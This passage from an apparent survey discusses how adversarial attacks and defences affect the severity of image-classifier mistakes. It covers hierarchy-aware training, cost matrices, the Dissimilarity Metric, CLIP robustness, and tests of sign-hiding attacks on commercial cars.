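One of them tried to reduce severe errors by training a network on attacks aimed at random classes outside the correct group. On CIFAR-100, the network's coarse accuracy under untargeted PGD was 40.8%, compared with 37.0% after ordinary adversarial training. But when the attack tried every label outside the group, its coarse accuracy was 21.0%, compared with 24.0% after ordinary adversarial training. A random target is often hard to reach, so the training may have included too few of the easier targets that an attack finds by trying every label.

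The other defence added a second term to the loss. It computed the probability of each group by adding up those of its classes, and penalised the network for putting probability outside the correct group:

$$\ell = -\log p_y - \log \sum_{k \in z} p_k$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class and $z$ is its group. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Coarse accuracy | Ordinary loss | Loss with group term |
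|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.6% | 95.6% |
| Untargeted PGD on the ordinary loss | 84.1% | 87.4% |
| Untargeted PGD on the loss with group term | 78.0% | 81.1% |
| Every outside label as target | 77.4% | 22.3% |

The group term improves the result by three or four points in the first three rows but worsens it by 55 in the last. A researcher who had stopped at untargeted PGD would have recommended the much worse network, even after adapting the attack to the new loss. The cause isn't clear, but the group term may have made its own gradient less useful to an attacker without moving the boundary between animals and vehicles farther from the images.

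This result weakens any claim about severity based only on untargeted attacks, though such claims may still be true. CHAT, at least, kept its small advantage under attacks that used the tree.

### Does ordinary adversarial training already make errors milder?

Adversarial training might reduce severity without any tree. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* supports this idea. It removes a network's non-linear parts, which leaves in effect one weight vector per class, and compares these vectors by their cosine. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the cosines were close to 1 within the animals and within the non-animals, and close to −1 between the two groups. Standard training produced no such clear pattern. If the full networks separate the two groups in the same way, it should be hard for an attack to make a robust network mistake a vehicle for an animal.

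Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022), in *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, found a seemingly opposite result. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 and measured severity only on the errors, using the WordNet path similarity between the wrong and correct labels and the share of errors that stayed in the correct group. The adversarially trained network made considerably worse mistakes than the standard one, even on heavily perturbed images.

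Both results can be right, because the first concerns how often attacks cross between groups and the second concerns the average severity of errors. In Ma and colleagues' tests with untargeted PGD on CIFAR-10, 80% of the standard network's errors stayed in the correct group, against 76% for the adversarially trained network. But the standard network misclassified every image and the adversarially trained one only about half, so errors between groups fell from 20% to 13% of all images. On CIFAR-100, the share of errors that stayed in the correct group rose slightly with adversarial training, from 37% to 39%. Adversarial training can thus reduce the number of severe errors while barely changing the average severity of errors, or even raising it.

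Abreu and colleagues then tried using the meaning of the classes in training. For each image, they picked a random target from the five classes closest to the correct one in WordNet, used PGD to push the image towards that target, and trained the network on the perturbed image. They hoped this would draw related classes together, so that any errors would be between related classes.

With the original label, the method failed at both perturbation sizes tested. Splitting the label equally between the original class and the target helped slightly, but the network still did worse than one with standard training. Training with the split label for 200 passes through the data, followed by 100 passes of standard training, worked. Under large perturbations, the resulting network made the mildest errors of all the models compared, but on clean images the standard network's errors were still milder.

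The tests also covered 19 natural corruptions, such as blur and changes in contrast. At the highest intensity, the staged network made milder errors than the standard one for 15 of the 19. At the lowest intensity, the standard network made the mildest errors for 11 corruptions and the staged network for the other 8.

Abreu and colleagues suggest that the second stage lets the network use non-robust features again, which are patterns that help with classification but that people can't see and attackers can easily exploit. If they are right, the features that make a network vulnerable also help keep its errors sensible.

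The staged network is largely untested as a defence against attackers. All the attacks in the experiment were untargeted and none aimed for severity, and the group term had also looked good under those conditions. Because training ends with 100 passes over unaltered images, the network may also have little resistance left to being fooled, whatever the severity of the error. Some of the perturbations were also large enough to change what the picture shows. In one example, a ship acquired a visible wheel, so it was barely a mistake for the network to call it an automobile. The results on natural corruptions are more convincing, because corruptions such as blur are not designed to get around a defence.

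### Vision-language models

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with the embeddings of class names, so researchers can test it on superclasses just by changing those names. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) uses this flexibility to make ordinary errors milder, though its method doesn't address attacks. A language model uses the class tree to write the descriptions that CLIP compares with the image.

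Earlier methods, such as TeCoA, continue CLIP's training on attacked images but attack only the exact classes. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the group that devised MIM) describes a method that looks for a single perturbation that raises the loss at several levels of the class tree at once, from "wolf" to "canine" to "mammal", and trains CLIP to resist it. The method places the embeddings in hyperbolic space, where the room for separate points grows very quickly towards the edge. A tree fits well there, with general terms near the centre and specific ones farther out.

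The averages below cover 15 datasets. The attack is AutoAttack with a limit of 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. The method in the middle row also trains on superclasses, but in ordinary space.

| Training | Class, clean | Class, attacked | Superclass, clean | Superclass, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.6% | 37.6% | 61.8% | 47.2% |
| With superclasses, ordinary space | 53.2% | 38.2% | 68.3% | 55.4% |
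| With superclasses, hyperbolic space | 62.1% | 42.7% | 71.7% | 57.1% |

The ten-point gain in superclass accuracy under attack is larger than CHAT's or HAR's on the full CIFAR-100. Eight of those points come from training on superclasses, and the hyperbolic space mainly helps with exact classes. As with CHAT, the improvement is about as large on clean images as under attack, so the model has become better at recognising superclasses in general.

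TeCoA, from 2023, is also easy to beat. AoS, a 2025 method that doesn't use a class tree, reached 42.2% on exact classes under attack, only half a percentage point less than Dong and colleagues' method. When Dong and colleagues raised the limit to 4 for both training and testing, their method's accuracy fell to 14.7%, compared with 14.1% for AoS.

The evaluation is stronger than that of most earlier work in one respect, because its attacks on superclasses target the superclass itself. But it doesn't measure severity in the sense of AM or DM. For example, horse and zebra belong to the superclass "equine", so mistaking a horse for a cow counts as a superclass error, the same as mistaking it for a teapot. The superclass "car" in this tree includes both taxis and freight cars, so confusing those two counts as correct.

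Dong and colleagues also tested how much errors in the tree matter by assigning some ImageNet classes to random superclasses. With 200 of the 1,000 classes misplaced, accuracy on exact classes under AutoAttack fell only from 44.6% to 43.1%. The method therefore kept about three quarters of its advantage over TeCoA, which scored 39.1%. They expect a completely random tree to remove that advantage.

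## When does a higher severity score mean greater harm?

Whether a more distant label is worse depends on what people do with the label, but attacks and defences built on a class tree rely on the assumption that it is. Distance from the correct class can be measured by the model's weights, by meaning or by the harm the mistake causes, and a wrong class can be far by one measure and close by another.

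Speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 differ by a single digit. They are close in meaning, and a network will probably learn similar templates for them, but a car that reads 80 instead of 30 may speed up outside a school. A teapot and a dog are far apart in both meaning and learned templates, but if a photo album files a teapot under "dog", the owner gets one odd search result.

Jeanneret and colleagues give an example from video surveillance. Mistaking "playing" for "running" does little harm, but mistaking "robbing" for "running" could have severe consequences. They use the example to argue for hierarchical distance, but it better illustrates misclassification cost. A tree of human actions could easily put playing and robbing equally far from running, yet missing the robbery is worse because a guard should respond to it.

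Distance between classes is a reasonable guide to harm when similar classes call for similar actions. Someone searching for pictures of beagles will probably mind getting a basset hound less than getting a school bus.

### Stating the costs directly

Instead of inferring harm from similarity, somebody can write it down. A cost matrix $C$ has one row and one column for each class, and its entry $C_{jk}$ is the cost of giving an input of class $j$ the label $k$. Correct labels cost nothing. The expected cost under attack is then the average over the attacked images:

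$$\text{mean cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(\text{truth}_i, \text{post}_i)$$

The Dissimilarity Metric (DM) has the same form but uses the normalised rank in place of the cost. Using DM to measure harm therefore assumes a cost matrix in which the cost rises by the same amount at every step along every row.

Suppose a car's sign reader has five classes. This is its row for the 30 limit, with invented costs:

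| Rank | Label given to a 30 limit | Likely result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 limit | correct speed | 0 |
| 1 | 80 limit | car speeds up | 50 |
| 2 | stop sign | car brakes suddenly | 10 |
| 3 | parking sign | car keeps its current speed | 2 |
| 4 | advertising poster | car keeps its current speed | 2 |

One attack makes the classifier label ten pictures of a 30 speed-limit sign as 80-limit signs, and another makes it label all ten as posters. The first attack has a DM of 0.25 and a mean cost of 50, while the second has a DM of 1 and a mean cost of 2. The poster attack is therefore four times as severe by DM, but the 80-limit attack is 25 times as harmful by mean cost.

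### Training against costly errors

*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) builds a cost matrix into training. It starts from a method by Wong and Kolter that can prove an image safe from attack. For each wrong class $k$, the method computes a lower bound $J_k$ on the correct class's lead over $k$ under any permitted perturbation. If $J_k$ is positive, no permitted perturbation can produce the label $k$.

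Wong and Kolter's training tries to raise this bound for every wrong class. Zhang and Evans raise it only for costly ones, by adding a term to the ordinary loss. For an image of class $y$, the term is

$$\alpha \log\left(1 + \sum_{k} C_{yk}\, e^{-J_k}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much robustness counts relative to accuracy on clean images. Classes with zero cost drop out of the sum, so the network doesn't use its capacity to resist harmless errors.

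The table shows some results for handwritten digits, with a perturbation limit of 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale, and for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 2 on the 0-to-255 scale. Each percentage is the share of relevant images for which the method could not rule out a costly error.

| Costly errors | Trained against all errors | Trained against costly errors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 22.28% | 5.75% |
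| Any odd digit misread | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| Frog labelled as bird | 19.90% | 1.20% |
| Animal labelled as vehicle | 16.67% | 7.42% |
| Vehicle labelled as animal | 12.07% | 8.00% |

The improvement was generally largest when few kinds of error were costly. Accuracy on clean digits hardly changed, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 68% to between 72% and 73% for the three tasks in the table. The network may have become easier to push into zero-cost errors, because the added term does not penalize them.

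For the network trained against all errors, the method couldn't rule out a 9 being read as a 4 for 10% of the 9s. The figure for a 1 being read as a 9 was only 0.26% of the 1s. Zhang and Evans observe that vulnerability seems to increase with the visual similarity between classes. If so, DM gives its lowest scores to the errors that an attacker can cause most easily, and some of those may be very harmful.

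Zhang and Evans also tried graded costs, loosely based on cheque forgery. They assigned a cost of $(i-j)^2$ to changing a digit $i$ to a higher digit $j$, and zero to changing it to a lower one. For each image, they added up the costs of all the labels that the method couldn't rule out. Their training reduced the average of these sums from 2.245 to 0.947. An attacker can produce only one label at a time, so the largest single cost would be a better measure of the worst case. The costs also ignore the digit's position, although changing a 1 to a 9 matters far more in the thousands than in the pence.

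They acknowledge that neither dataset has an obvious cost matrix for a real security problem. The experiments therefore show that training can follow a given matrix, but they don't test whether anyone can write a good one.

Zhang and Evans's method works only on small networks. Xin and colleagues' guarantees, which cover only the errors a user lists as costly, work on larger networks and more realistic images. They also trained networks to widen the gap between the correct class and the costly ones. With a single costly pair of CIFAR-10 classes, their guarantee covered 93.5% of the relevant images, compared with 92.4% for Zhang and Evans's method. Overall accuracy improved more, from 61.2% to 80.9%.

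Xin and colleagues' most realistic test used HAM10k, a collection of skin lesion photographs, and weighted calling a malignant lesion benign ten times as heavily as the opposite error. The eight training methods they compared had similar accuracy, from 80.5% to 83.2%, but the share of malignant lesions detected ranged from 0.8% to 41.3%. Their own method was best on both measures. It also guaranteed protection for 34.4% of the cost-sensitive images, compared with at most 21.7% for the others. It still missed most malignant lesions, even without an attack.

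DM would not help on this task. With two classes, the only wrong label always has a normalised rank of 1, so DM equals the error rate and gives a missed tumour the same score as a false alarm.

### What a cost matrix requires

A program can compute a similarity matrix from a network's weights or a list of class names. Building a cost matrix also requires someone to know what the system will do with each label and who will bear the consequences. The entries have to differ by the direction of the error, as with tumours, and their sizes matter as well as their ranking.

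Suppose one attack makes a classifier miss five malignant tumours and another causes 60 false alarms. If a missed tumour is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the false alarms are worse, by 60 to 50. If it is 20 times as harmful, the missed tumours are worse, by 100 to 60. The order changes at a ratio of 12. When nobody can defend an exact ratio, reporting this threshold is more useful than picking one number.

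The number of entries is another obstacle, since ImageNet has 999,000 ordered pairs of classes, too many to weight one by one. It is easier to group the labels by the action they trigger. If a sign reader's labels lead to six different actions, it needs only 30 weights, one for each pairing of a correct action with a wrong one, however many signs it recognises. Zhang and Evans grouped classes in a similar way in one of their CIFAR-10 tests. They gave labelling a vehicle as an animal ten times the weight of labelling it as another vehicle, and gave errors on animals zero weight.

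The harm from a mistake also depends on the circumstances. Reading a speed limit of 30 as 80 is more dangerous beside a school at midday than on an empty road at night. Each entry in the matrix has to be an average over such situations, but an attacker can choose the worst one. An average taken from ordinary driving could therefore understate the harm of an attack.

### Can DM compare two models?

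In its original form, DM takes its ranking of classes from the model under attack. Suppose an attack makes two networks label the same ten beagles as fire engines. If "fire engine" has a normalised rank of 0.7 in the first network's row for "beagle" and 0.5 in the second's, the networks' DMs are 0.7 and 0.5, even though they assign the same labels.

A severity score computed from a network's weights can even favour a worse model. If a badly trained network had learned almost the same template for beagles and fire engines, confusing them would score close to zero. The low score would correctly show that the error is predictable from the weights, but the error would be no less harmful to users.

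Filus and Cruz-Duarte therefore combine three different scales when they average DMs over three networks. This matters less for comparing target tables, because they tested every table on the same three networks.

Mopuri and colleagues found that four networks' class similarities agreed closely, but even small differences can move a distant class by dozens of places in the ranking. The variance between networks, calculated for each pair of classes, had a standard deviation almost as large as its mean, so the networks must disagree considerably more about some pairs than about others. The nearest classes stand out more clearly, so their ranks are probably more stable.

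Averaging over many images may not cancel these differences when an attack gives most images the same few labels. A difference of a few hundredths in DM therefore isn't enough to decide which network is safer.

The remedy is to score every model with the same outside ranking, so that identical labels always get identical scores. Filus and Żarski do this in the WordNet version of their score. Four of the networks they trained reached almost the same accuracy but differed in how closely their errors followed their own template similarities. Such a difference could come from either the errors or the rankings, but scoring with WordNet rules out the rankings.

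*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* defines class distances using three outside sources: WordNet, the average pixel difference between selected training images, and DreamSim, a model adjusted to match human judgements of how alike two images look. The paper rescales the distances separately for each correct class, which makes the three versions easier to compare.

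A shared source makes the scores consistent, but they can still be a poor guide to harm. Two speed-limit signs are likely to be close by any of these measures, even though confusing them can be dangerous. Computing DM with two or more sources at least shows whether the ranking of the models depends on the choice of source.

### From a wrong label to a wrong action

Even a good cost matrix can mislead when applied to single images, because many systems combine several images before they act. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested this in commercial cars with hiding attacks, in which patterns stuck to a sign are meant to stop the system from detecting it.

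They reproduced three published attacks on stop signs and 25 mph signs, building each with two publicly available detectors. They drove four recent car models past the signs at 5 mph in daylight on a rooftop parking lot. Not every car could read both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, sign and car, each tested three times.

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, it hid a stop sign from the same car model in all three runs of each. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other models. The 6.67% comes from few runs in easy conditions, but it shows that success against research models is a poor predictor of success against a commercial system.

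Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is partly responsible. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to keep working for the whole approach, whereas one that makes a false sign appear may need to work only once.

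Suppose a car has $m$ separate chances to detect and memorise a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability $x$. If these outcomes are independent, the probabilities of fooling the whole system are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, the hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and the appearing attack about 97%. The average over single frames would be 50% for both attacks.

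Wang and colleagues applied a fuller version of these formulas to measurements on research models that the attacker knew completely. One hiding attack succeeded on 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate against a system with memory was 6.6%. For another, the corresponding figures were 87.1% and 45.1%. These estimates also multiply probabilities as if the outcomes were independent, so they would be too low if an attack that works at one distance tends to work at the next.

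Memory can't explain every failed attack on the cars. The one car that showed no sign of memory resisted all six attacks tried on it, and the only car that an attack fooled did have memory. Differences between the research detectors and the cars' own detectors may matter as much as memory.

None of these tests replaced one sign with another, so they don't show whether a more distant label affects a car more. They do show that an average over frames, whether a success rate, a DM or a cost, can be a misleading measure of an attack. If an attack makes a car read a 30 limit as an 80 limit in half the frames, the car might memorise the correct sign, the false one or both. The harm depends on which reading the car then follows, so the costs should apply to its final response rather than to each frame.

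### What to report

DM should come with errors-only severity and with robust accuracy, or with the fooling rate (FR) if the classifier labelled every clean image correctly.

Comparing severity scores under attack with those on clean images shows what the attack added. In Jeanneret and colleagues' results, the average mistake (AM) under PGD was 3.20 for a network trained and tested with a perturbation limit of 4, and 3.71 for one with a limit of 8. None of this difference came from the attack, because the AMs on clean images were already 3.21 and 3.76.

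A report also needs to name the similarity source and explain how it handles ties. If it makes a claim about harm, it should state how much harm it assigns to each error and whether the experiment tested single images or the response of a complete system.

Papers should report the distribution of ranks over images along with the mean. Filus and Cruz-Duarte give the standard deviation, minimum and maximum of DM, but they compute these across runs, and each run's value is already an average. The invented results below, for 1,000 classes, show what a fuller report could look like.

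| | Clean | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 10% | 40% |
| Errors-only severity | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| DM | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Images at ranks 1–99 | 14% | 35% | 15% |
| Images at ranks 100–499 | 4% | 35% | 16% |
| Images at ranks 500–999 | 2% | 20% | 29% |

The two attacks have the same DM. Attack A is worse if every error matters, since it leaves 90% of the images with a wrong label, compared with 60% for attack B. If only very distant errors matter, attack B is worse, since it causes them in 29% of the images, compared with 20% for attack A.

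The distribution of ranks is sometimes enough to compare two attacks without knowing exactly how harmful each error is. If one attack moves at least as many images past every rank as another does, its mean harm is at least as high, provided that harm depends only on rank and never falls as rank rises. Attacks A and B don't meet this condition, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much worse the distant errors are. This method wouldn't help with the speed-limit signs, because the nearest wrong label there is the most harmful.
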